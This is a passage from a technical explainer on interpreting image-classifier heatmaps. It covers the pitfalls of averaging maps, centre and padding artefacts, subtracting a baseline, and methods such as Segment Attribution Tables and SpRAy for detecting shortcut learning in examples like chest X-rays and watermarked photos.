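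Two further measures distinguish these cases. The first is the standard deviation at each position, which is 0.35 on the left and right in the mixed set and 0 in the uniform set. The second is the share of maps in which both sides are bright. With a threshold of 0.4, each side is bright in half of the mixed maps, but no mixed map has both sides bright, while every uniform map does. Such mixtures also occur in practice. In the detector study, the average map for giraffes shows one animal facing left laid over another facing right. This is easy to recognise because a giraffe has only one head, but a similar mixture would be harder to recognise in a map of blurred patches.

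Averaging can also create a peak where few of the individual maps have one. In the ship example of Lapuschkin and colleagues, the average map is brightest in the centre of the image, although the individual maps mark the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow. The average correctly shows that relevance is highest at the centre, but this explains almost nothing about how the model recognises ships. To see how such a peak can arise, suppose each map is a strip of five cells with a bright patch three cells wide. The patch covers cells 1 to 3 in one map, cells 2 to 4 in another, and cells 3 to 5 in a third. Cell 3 has the highest average because it is bright in all three maps, though it is the middle of the patch in only one. Wider patches make the effect stronger, so coarse maps such as those of Grad-CAM are especially prone to it.

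Averaging can also hide differences between individuals in registered brain scans. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* compares two people whom a network had classified as Alzheimer's patients with a score above 90%. In one, the relevance lay mostly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. In the other, frontal areas contributed much more. So a hippocampus that is bright in the average may not be bright in every patient's map. The study chose these two people because their maps differed most among the confident cases, so they don't show how common such differences are.

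### A bright corner in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give an instructive average map in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data. A network that could recognise the hospital could therefore use it as a powerful shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

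Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, to test whether this was possible. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They then made heatmaps for a sample of 100 NIH X-rays from the network's last convolutional layer, which has 7 by 7 cells. They applied the softmax to the three hospital scores in each cell separately, giving each cell its own probability for NIH.

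The corners were strongest in the average of these maps. In the individual X-rays that the researchers print, the heat lies on a small metal token, which would explain the pattern. Radiology technicians place this token on the patient, in a corner of the picture, to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals.

Zech and colleagues also counted how many of the 49 cells in each X-ray gave a probability of at least 95% for NIH on their own. The average was 35.7, or 73% of the picture, and the counts ranged from 21 to 49. They concluded that the network didn't need the token to recognise the hospital, and they suspect it used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. So the bright corner was real, but covering up the tokens would probably not have solved the problem.

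The 35.7 sufficient cells can't be counted as independent clues, because cells in the last layer of a deep network draw on far more of the picture than the blocks they stand for. Some of them may carry information from the token itself. Cutting the X-rays into pieces and classifying each piece separately would have tested this directly.

Because probabilities can't exceed 1, a probability map makes strong and very strong evidence look much the same. Cells at 0.95 and 0.9999 have nearly the same colour, but NIH's lead in score over the other two hospitals combined is about 2.9 in the first and 9.2 in the second. To make the token stand out in single images, Zech and colleagues had to use the scores instead, subtracting those of the other two hospitals from the NIH score and then subtracting the mean over the whole picture. The average map in their figure therefore shows where there is any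 evidence for NIH, while the single maps show where that evidence is stronger than the average for that picture.

These maps explain the network trained to identify the hospital, so they don't show what the pneumonia networks relied on. Other experiments provide the evidence that those networks used an X-ray's hospital of origin. When Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal pneumonia rates at NIH and Mount Sinai, the AUC was about the same on new data from those hospitals (0.739) as on data from Indiana (0.732). When they made nearly all pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the first two hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

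Some cues have no position. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues later looked at the X-rays and noticed that the emergency department's machines stored images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. They also found distinctive text on these images. An average map might mark the text, but no bright region could have revealed the inversion, because it affects every pixel.

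### Why the centre is usually bright

Almost any class of photographs should produce a bright centre, because photographers tend to put the subject there. *Gaze Distribution Analysis and Saliency Prediction Across Age Groups* (2017) gives this photographer bias as a possible reason why viewers also tend to look at the middle of a picture. A classifier that relies on the object itself will therefore have heat in the centre for most classes.

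The pointing game makes it possible to put a number on this. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced this test, which counts a hit when the brightest point of a heatmap falls on an object of the right class. For comparison, the paper included a "method" that ignores the picture and always points at the centre. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, it scored 69.5%. LRP on one of the networks scored 68.1%, slightly worse than not looking. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) ran the game again with newer methods. These are its results for the network ResNet-50, in percent:

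| Brightest point | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Deconvolution | 68.6 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| Gradient | 72.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |

How bright the centre of an averaged heatmap should be depends on the photographs, so each dataset needs its own baseline. The same is true of hit rates. A hit rate of 70% would be outstanding on COCO, which is larger than VOC and has more crowded scenes, but on VOC it is no evidence that the maps find the object.

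Findings in medical images also tend to appear in typical positions. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) points out that in mammography, a fixed map of where lesions usually lie can score higher at locating them than trained classifiers' heatmaps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), one network's Grad-CAM map peaked on the finding in 57.5% of cases, compared with a hit rate of 88.8% for radiologists. For enlarged hearts in the NIH data, the same network reached 96.4%. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so guessing the same position every time would probably also do well.

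Averaging alone can produce a centred blob. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) averaged a transformer's attention maps over a random sample of photographs from thousands of classes. The average map for the token that summarises the image had a blob in the middle, which they attributed to most of the photographs showing a single object. Since the sample wasn't limited to one class, the blob can't be specific to any class.

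### Marks that the network itself leaves

A bright edge needs a different explanation, because few photographers put the subject there. In a convolutional network, each cell of a layer is computed from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 by 3 cells. At the border, part of that neighbourhood doesn't exist, so the network fills the gap with zeros, which is called padding. Padding happens inside the network at layer after layer, unlike the strips that Lapuschkin and colleagues' software had added to the aeroplane pictures.

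Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, discovered the effects of padding while investigating a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one video frame but missed it in the next, when the light had moved only slightly. They averaged the detector's internal channels over the whole test set and saw straight lines near the borders that resembled nothing in the street scenes. When they gave the network an image of only zeros, the streets disappeared from the averages but the lines remained. The disturbance began as a border one cell wide in the second layer, then thickened and moved inwards. In one scene, a light inside an affected band scored only 7%, and moving the picture up or down restored a high score.

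The usual picture size makes the effect of padding lopsided. Networks such as ResNet halve the grid five times, and with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, these steps in effect use the padding zeros only at the top and left. Sizes one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225, avoid this. Retraining at 225 pixels made the networks' filters more symmetrical and raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.65% to 76.01%. Grad-CAM maps are weighted sums of channels affected by padding, so a line or a bright strip along the top of an average map may come from padding.

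It is hard to predict whether padding will make a border brighter or darker. A corner pixel feeds into fewer computations than one in the middle (four rather than nine for a single 3 by 3 filter), which should weaken its influence. But the zeros used as padding also mark where the picture ends, and some neurons learn to respond to them. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) concludes that the vast majority of networks trained with zero padding probably contain such neurons.

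Vision transformers have a different problem. Darcet and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a large model, about 2% of the patches had internal values roughly ten times as large as the others. These patches were mostly in plain background, such as sky, and appeared as isolated bright spots in attention maps. They held little information about their own part of the picture but a good deal about the whole. The researchers think the model reuses uninformative patches as storage space. When they added a few extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the outliers disappeared.

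Stray patches were more common near the border, where photographs tend to show background, and at some positions more than 20% of the patches were stray. If each has a heat of 1, they add more than 0.2 to the average at those positions, so an average of attention maps could have bright edges for every class. Stray patches would do little harm if they were spread evenly, because a patch with a heat of 1 in 2% of the images adds only 0.02 to the average.

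Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found outliers in several small models too, but not in all. They also found that a bright spot in an attention map doesn't always correspond to a patch with unusually large internal values, so checking for large values can miss it. Registers did clean up the attention maps of DINOv2. For models that are already trained, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers by editing the activity of the neurons that create them.

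*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes artefacts that are a worse problem for averaging, and traces them to the position embeddings, the numbers that encode each patch's location in a transformer. These artefacts stayed in about the same place from one video frame to the next while the scene changed, and similar patterns appeared when the input was all zeros. A model trained without position embeddings didn't produce the artefacts. Averaging more maps reduces random noise but not a pattern that is always in the same place, so with enough images that pattern may become the clearest thing in the average.

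How much of this gets into a heatmap depends on the method. *DEX-AR* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, shows stray spots in corners and on plain walls in raw attention maps, but not in gradient-based maps of the same pictures. The comparison is only visual, but it is a good reason not to average raw attention.

### Subtracting what one would expect anyway

The remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is a second average that contains the expected brightness but not the effect in question. Three useful baselines are the average map of the other classes, the average map of an untrained network with the same design, and the average position of the object, taken from hand-drawn outlines. Here is a made-up example for the class "horse". Each column adds up to 1, and the numbers in brackets are the horse average minus the baseline.

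| Region | Horse average | Other classes | Untrained network | Position of the horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-left corner | 0.25 | 0.05 (+0.20) | 0.10 (+0.15) | 0.03 (+0.22) |
| Centre | 0.50 | 0.60 (−0.10) | 0.30 (+0.20) | 0.70 (−0.20) |
| Top edge | 0.15 | 0.15 (0.00) | 0.30 (−0.15) | 0.07 (+0.08) |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.20 (−0.10) | 0.30 (−0.20) | 0.20 (−0.10) |

In the raw average, the centre is twice as bright as the corner. Compared with other classes, though, the centre is darker than usual, and only the corner is unusually bright. The corner also has far more heat than the horses' position would explain, so it is the region to investigate. The top edge is also brighter than the horses' position would explain, but it is equally bright for other classes, so it probably has nothing to do with horses. Comparison with the untrained network shows that training, and not just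 the network's design, made the centre bright.

Each baseline can also hide something. If the network uses a date stamp in the corner for every class, subtracting the other classes removes the stamp from the result. Comparing the heatmap with the horses' own position won't reveal a mark printed on the animal, such as a race number. An untrained network lacks any artefacts that develop during training. Darcet and colleagues saw their outlier patches appear only after a third of the training, so an untrained DINOv2 wouldn't show them. (Networks with random weights are also used to test whether a heatmap method is faithful.) For artefacts tied to position, a blank picture shown to the trained network is a better baseline, as in experiments by Alsallakh and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues.

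Brain researchers use healthy people as a baseline. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, describes summarising a brain region's relevance by its sum, its mean (which accounts for the region's size), or its gain over healthy controls. The gain can mislead when the maps explain the Alzheimer's score and come from LRP. LRP distributes the score across the image, and healthy people get low scores, so their maps contain little relevance and subtracting them changes almost nothing. Scaling both average maps to the same total before subtracting lets the comparison show differences in where the relevance falls.

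One can also subtract the map for a class's rivals from the map for that class within a single picture, so that both maps share the same framing, padding and background. Zech and colleagues did this to bring out the metal token. In the pointing game, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* subtracted a map for "not this class" from its map for the class. On the difficult VOC images, its accuracy with one network rose from 60.4% to 72.3%. Subtraction doesn't work with plain gradients, because the two maps have the same magnitudes and subtracting them leaves an empty map.

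Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have long faced the same bias. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a score that counts only what a model predicts beyond a fixed preference for the centre. It also cautions that removing the centre entirely may be a mistake, since people do look there. Similarly, if a horse is in the middle of the picture and a classifier recognises it by its head, the heat in the middle is correct, even if subtraction removes it. A difference near zero means that the region isn't special to the class, but the network may still rely on it heavily.

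Subtracting a baseline also can't separate images that the average has already mixed. In the left and right example, subtracting a baseline of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) from the mean of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) gives (+0.25, −0.5, +0.25), so the model still appears to use both sides at once. The two groups of fifty become visible only if one sorts the individual maps before averaging them.

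## Grouping heatmaps by image part and by similarity

An average heatmap misleads when the classifier uses several strategies for one class, or when the same object appears in different places. Researchers can avoid this and still analyze the whole class by adding up the heat for each kind of image part, so that all watermarks count together wherever they are. They can also have an algorithm group similar heatmaps, then look at each group.

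The main reasons to leave most of the work to a computer are the number of heatmaps and the limits of a viewer's attention. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes piecing together a model's behaviour from thousands or even millions of explanations as tiring and laborious, and adds that success depends on the viewer's perception and knowledge of the subject. Grouping by computer largely avoids these problems, as averaging does, but someone must first decide what counts as the same part of a picture, or as a similar map, and a bad decision distorts the whole analysis.

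### The heat on one named part

The simplest measure starts from a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to one part of the picture, such as a watermark or an eye. The part's mean score is the average heat of those pixels:

$$\bar{a}_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} H_p$$

$H_p$ is the heat at pixel $p$, and $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the mask $M$. Suppose a tag has 100 pixels with a heat of 0.5 each, and a horse has 10,000 pixels with a heat of 0.02 each. The tag's mean heat is 25 times the horse's, but the horse has four times as much total heat (200 against 50). The mean is useful for finding small, bright regions, but it doesn't measure how much of the total heat they hold.

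Pfau and colleagues used this measure, which they called global saliency, to study the ink on skin photographs. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object, to find the ink in 12,563 pictures. They then trained diagnostic networks on data with different links between ink and diagnosis. In the original data, the share of pictures with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. In a balanced version, it was 66% for every diagnosis. Balanced training should make the heat on ink more even across diagnoses. Its variance between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.33).

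The network trained on the original data put an unusually large amount of heat on ink in pictures of melanoma. The frequency of ink can't fully explain this, because only 58% of the melanoma pictures had ink, a smaller share than for four of the other six diagnoses. The researchers suspect the reason is that ink resembles dark pigment, but the measure can't confirm this because it shows only how much heat the ink receives.

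Pfau and colleagues also checked whether heat on ink predicted errors. For most diagnoses, accuracy fell as they included pictures with more heat on ink. For melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, it rose, as one would expect if the network took ink as evidence for these two diagnoses. Over the whole validation set, however, two of the combinations of heatmap method and summary they tried didn't predict errors at all. The most direct evidence came from blanking out everything except the ink. The network trained on the original data kept its prediction for 52% of the pictures even without the lesion, while the balanced network switched to the catch-all diagnosis "Other" for 79%.

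### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens point out that a mean score for ink is hard to interpret alone, because its size depends on the model, the data and the heatmap method. Someone also has to suspect ink before measuring it. In their Segment Attribution Tables, Hinns and Martens rank many named parts of each picture by mean score, so that each part can be compared with the others. Ranking also avoids most of the scaling problem, because it compares parts only within the same map.

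For heatmaps with negative values, Hinns and Martens average the values in each part and then take the absolute value of that mean. A part whose strong positive and negative values cancel out therefore gets a low value. A part that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it, so a high rank doesn't mean the part is evidence for the class.

Different pictures contain different parts, and there are two ways of combining their tables. Relative aggregation averages a part's scores only over the pictures in which the program found it. Absolute aggregation uses all pictures and gives a missing part a score of zero. Here is a made-up example with four pictures:

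| Part | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Watermark | missing | missing | 0.8 | missing | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The watermark ranks first under relative aggregation and last under absolute aggregation. The relative figure measures how bright the watermark is when there is one, while the absolute figure also reflects how rarely a watermark appears.

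Hinns and Martens tried the method on VGG16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, using the hundred pictures they had selected for each class. For each class, ChatGPT proposed twelve typical parts and the researchers edited the list. DINO-X, a segmentation model that finds objects named in a text prompt, outlined the parts in the pictures. For Chihuahuas, the most influential parts were all on the face, with the eyes ranked first. This is plausible, since ImageNet's pictures mostly show these dogs facing the camera.

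To test whether one part outranks another, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two parts picture by picture to see whether the differences lean in one direction more than expected by chance. Twelve parts make 66 pairs, a few of which would probably look different by chance, so the researchers applied Holm's correction. The ears and the head didn't differ significantly. A significant difference means that the order is stable across pictures, given these heatmaps and masks, but the order can still be wrong if the heatmaps are unfaithful.

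The tables are more informative when they compare two models. Hinns and Martens used photographs of six actions, with each action tied to a setting in the training images, such as climbing to rock walls and diving to underwater scenes. They trained one network on these images and another of the same design on a mixture that included other settings. The second network gave the person more weight in all three classes they examined. But the person came first in only one of the six tables, so both networks seemed to rely heavily on the background.

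### A watermark on some of the zebras

In their most useful experiment, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras after putting a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They varied how common the watermark was. In the tables, they replaced "neck", the least influential of their twelve names, with "watermark". They computed LRP maps on a fully watermarked test set. In one table the watermark's mean score was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

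The watermark stood out clearly once 15% of the zebra pictures used for training had it, but even at 25%, the networks' accuracy on marked and unmarked test pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the share of marked zebras rose further, the difference grew to 50 points, at which stage the network classified every unmarked picture as a horse. The watermark's average rank changed much less over the same range, from about 2.3 to 1.5, so it gave an early warning of the problem but was a poor measure of how serious it was.

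Between 15% and 25%, the ranks and the accuracy seem inconsistent. Hinns and Martens conclude that the networks had begun to use the watermark in ways that don't show up in accuracy. They may well be right, because a watermark can raise the zebra score without changing the prediction. But the heatmaps may also have exaggerated the watermark's role. Measuring how much the zebra score changes when the watermark is removed would show which explanation is correct.

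The experiment also made the watermark easy to find, since the test pictures had it and the list of parts included it. Suppose instead that only 15% of the pictures in a review have a watermark, that it ranks first in all of these, and that the program finds the other eleven parts in every picture. Absolute aggregation gives a missing part the rank after the last, which is 12 here. The watermark's average rank is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 12 = 10.35, near the bottom of the table. Its relative rank is 1, but relative ranks are unreliable for rare parts because a single false detection can put a part at the top. Hinns and Martens therefore print the number of pictures next to each part's relative rank.

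Missing parts can also make different heatmap methods appear to agree. The researchers compared six methods on the Chihuahuas and got similar rankings, but they warn that this similarity can be misleading. All six rankings used the same masks, so a part that DINO-X often failed to find ranked low in every one.

### Names chosen in advance

Like a fixed checklist for raters, the list keeps any part that isn't on it out of the table, however bright that part is. ChatGPT drafted the lists and DINO-X found the parts from text, but a list of parts typical of a Chihuahua is unlikely to include a copyright tag. DINO-X can also choose the parts itself, but Hinns and Martens preferred to control the list and say that prompting needs expert oversight. They expect better segmentation and vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to help with wrong names and missed objects.

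A cruder method divides each image only into objects and surroundings, so the parts of the background don't need names. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the annotators' boxes around the objects in PASCAL VOC. For every class, they divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside. A high ratio means that the classifier relies mostly on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier relied far more on context than the neural network did, above all for boats and aeroplanes. The network's ratios were high for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same room. A researcher can notice a high ratio without already suspecting water or sky, but has to look at the images to find out what causes it.

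### The share of heat inside the lungs

Medical researchers can use anatomy in the same way. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, examined whether a pneumonia classifier treats men and women alike. They trained the same network five times and averaged the five Grad-CAM maps for each of 1,000 test X-rays, half of them from women. Two segmentation models outlined the lungs, and a doctor checked the outlines. The in-lung share is the heat inside the lungs divided by all the heat in the picture:

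| X-rays | Men | Women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| Pneumonia, detected | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| No pneumonia, classified correctly | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| No pneumonia, false alarm | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |
| Pneumonia, missed | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

The classifier raised 73 false alarms among 250 healthy women and 55 among 250 healthy men. The false alarms in women also had the lowest in-lung share, at 42.0%. This fits the idea that something outside the lungs, such as breast tissue, caused the network's errors. But the interval for the difference between men's and women's false alarms includes zero. Haupt and colleagues didn't test the idea by covering regions, and they treat the result as a hypothesis.

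They also caution against treating the in-lung share as the share of the decision that is based on the lungs. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so heat that belongs to the lungs can spill onto the ribs, the diaphragm or the edge of the picture. Comparing groups is safer than relying on the percentage itself, provided the spillover is similar in both groups.

Smaller lungs alone could also lower the in-lung share of the heat, because if heat were spread evenly over the picture, that share would equal the lungs' share of the area. Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected for size when they measured how much heat a game-playing network put on the ball and the paddle, dividing each object's share of the heat by its share of the picture. If one patient's lungs cover 30% of the picture and hold 60% of the heat, and another's cover 27% and hold 54%, both have a ratio of 2, although the uncorrected shares differ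 by six percentage points.

### Counting changed predictions instead of heat

The same division into named parts also works without heatmaps. As in occlusion, one edits a part and runs the classifier again, but records only whether the predicted class changes. Before their work on heatmaps, Hinns and Martens (2024) introduced counterfactual frequency tables, which count these changes by part name, in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. Because the tables count actual changes in the classifier's output, they don't depend on whether a heatmap is faithful.

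In the photographs of actions, they blurred one part at a time. In the climbing class, blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of all changed predictions, and blurring trees for 11.7%. This is consistent with the network's accuracy over all classes, which was 99.43% on the training pictures but 21.41% on pictures from other settings. But rock often fills a large part of a climbing photograph, so blurring it also damages more of the picture than blurring a tree does.

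A second experiment shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, or 5% of all the pictures. Editing the watermark changed the prediction in 1.2% of the training pictures, fewer than editing trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) or the horse itself (2.9%), so a reader ranking the parts this way would probably overlook the watermark. When the changes were counted as a share of the cases where each part was detected, the watermark came first at 24.5%. But banners followed at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%, so a reader who didn't know which of these the researchers had planted would have had several candidates.

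Blurring an image part can also fail to remove it. In the diving class, whose training pictures are mostly underwater, the most frequent entries were two changed predictions from blurring water, one from blurring a "teddy bear" and one from blurring grass. One likely reason is that blurred water still looks like water, and Hinns and Martens note that blurring calm water or snow may have little effect. A nearly empty table therefore doesn't prove that a shortcut is absent. Replacing the part with generated content is a stronger edit but can alter other things. When Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, predictions changed for about 70% of the water regions. In one printed example, the image generator had also altered the faces of the people on board and added some text.

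### Sorting maps by similarity

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the heatmaps of a class by similarity, without needing a list of names. A person then looks at each group to see what its heatmaps have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues carry out the analysis in six steps.

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture in the class.

2. Shrink all maps to the same size, 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell. This makes the analysis faster and less sensitive to tiny shifts. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side gave similar results.

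3. Build a neighbour graph. Each map is now a list of 400 numbers, so one can calculate the distance between any two maps. Link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 6 for 400 maps). Set $w_{ij}$ to 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and to 0 otherwise.

4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - W$. $W$ is the table of links, and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal.

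5. Calculate the eigenvalues of $L$, sort them from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.

6. Assign the maps to groups with a standard clustering algorithm applied to the eigenvectors, and inspect the groups.

The fifth step works because of what the Laplacian does to a list of values $v$ with one value per map:

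$$(Lv)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)$$

For each map, multiplying $v$ by $L$ adds up the differences between the map's value and its neighbours' values. If $v$ is 1 for every map in one separate group and 0 for all others, linked maps have equal values, so every difference is 0. Then $Lv = 0$, so $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Each separate group contributes one such eigenvalue.

Take five maps, of which A, B and C all have links to each other and D and E are linked only to one another. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with a jump after the second, so there are two groups. Real groups are seldom completely separate. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins C to D, the second eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.08. The jump is still obvious. As the groups overlap more, it shrinks and eventually disappears. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of $L$, which allows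 comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

This analysis found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: the horse with its rider, the hurdles and other features of riding competitions, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide pictures. The last two are the same shortcut, which probably formed two groups because squeezing both picture formats into the same square leaves the tag in different places. For the horse photographs themselves, and for the neural network's maps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The four groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures and weren't obvious in the pictures alone.

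### The aeroplanes' blue borders

The strongest evidence for computing over the whole class is the aeroplane shortcut described earlier. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the strips of plain blue at the borders when looking by eye. They compared the smallest eigenvalues of every class to decide which classes to examine more closely. For the neural network, the aeroplane class had unusually large jumps between them. One small group of aeroplane heatmaps had relevance along the padded strips at the top and bottom.

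They then tested whether the network used these strips by mirroring the picture into the margins, cropping the picture, or filling the margins with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On average, each change lowered the aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least, which suggests that the network had learned to associate aeroplanes with a smooth border of a sky-like colour. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain margins of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for wide pictures, whose margins are at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, whose margins are at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because people tilt the camera upwards to photograph a plane in flight, so there are no roofs or trees at the top or bottom of the picture.

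The network didn't depend mainly on these borders and could also recognise the aeroplanes themselves. This may be why people overlooked the shortcut, since most of the maps they saw would have looked reasonable. After the analysis, people still had to notice what the maps in the small group had in common and think of a way to test it.

### A watermark that moves

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it has the same weakness as the average map when an object changes position. If a map has only four cells, one for each corner, a watermark in the first corner gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and one in the second gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The distance between these maps is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, but each is only 0.87 away from a map with no clear pattern, where the heat is spread evenly as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). With enough pictures, the watermarks form up to four groups, one per corner, and each group is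 smaller and easier to overlook than a single one would be.

Hinns and Martens demonstrated this with handwritten digits placed in the four corners of a picture. The groups followed the digit's position, not its shape. The opposite error can occur when a logo and a date stamp in the same corner produce nearly identical maps and end up in one group. Segment Attribution Tables avoid this problem because they count a watermark under its name in any corner, but this requires the watermark to have been named.

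One remedy is to compare relevance scores from a layer inside the network. LRP passes through every layer on its way to the pixels, so one can stop early and record how much relevance each channel received. If a channel responds to watermarks, summing its scores over all positions gives the same value for (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so the clustering algorithm treats the two pictures as similar. The sum is necessary because each channel is itself a small grid that still records where the watermark was.

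Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe another advantage of inner layers. Features that overlap in the picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture, may occupy different channels, so clustering can separate them even though the pixel heatmaps can't. They also describe concept relevance propagation, a variant of LRP that sends relevance only through chosen channels, producing a separate heatmap for what those channels represent. Both approaches assume that a channel stands for something a person would recognise. People can't read inner-layer scores as a picture, so they have to go back to the original images to see what a group has in common.

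### When clustering doesn't find the groups

SpRAy's early successes were on small datasets. Anders and colleagues note that most applications involved only hundreds of images, and that the original procedure requires considerable manual analysis, especially on a dataset as large as ImageNet. They propose an extension that automates more of this analysis.

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers known groups. They used nine datasets made from five kinds of pictures, most of them in two versions. In eight datasets, they controlled how strongly a shortcut was correlated with the class. Each of the eight had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and only 10 pictures in each rare group, where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. The ninth contained microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, where follicle size was a natural shortcut for growth stage.

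For four of the nine datasets, they couldn't obtain usable groups. The four were the two versions of a set in which sex was a shortcut for blond hair, one of two sets in which the boldness of a watermark was a shortcut for smiling, and one of two sets of tissue samples in which the hospital's staining colours were a shortcut for cancer. The table gives the results for the rare groups in the other five. The last column follows from the percentages Delzer and Bender report.

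| Rare group | True size | Size according to SpRAy | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square on a dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bright square on a bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Bright square on a dark background (second version) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Cancer, colours of the rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
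| Early-stage follicle, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Growing follicle, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

SpRAy did very well on the squares, which are artificial pictures with little in them except brightness. On the faces, only 6 of the 30 pictures it placed in the first rare group belonged there. The method's original success also involved a watermark, but that one, a tag on horse pictures, was either present or absent and appeared in about a fifth of the class. In the faces, every picture had a watermark, its boldness varied continuously, and the rare groups made up 2% of each class.

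SpRAy can also sort samples poorly when neither group is small. In the tissue data that did yield groups, each of the two hospitals supplied 250 healthy samples. SpRAy's two groups for these samples were only 71% and 65% correct, where guessing would give about 50%.

Sometimes SpRAy found a different pattern from the one that Delzer and Bender were looking for. In one version of the tissue data, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image and happened to appear only among the healthy samples. In the blond-hair data, the groups often followed the colour of the background. These findings might be valuable to someone searching for unknown shortcuts, but they are errors for someone who needs to know which pictures contain a particular shortcut, and such errors can undermine an attempt to repair the model. One repair method retrains a network to be less sensitive to a labelled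 shortcut. On the smiling data, it raised accuracy, averaged over the groups, from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with labels from SpRAy.

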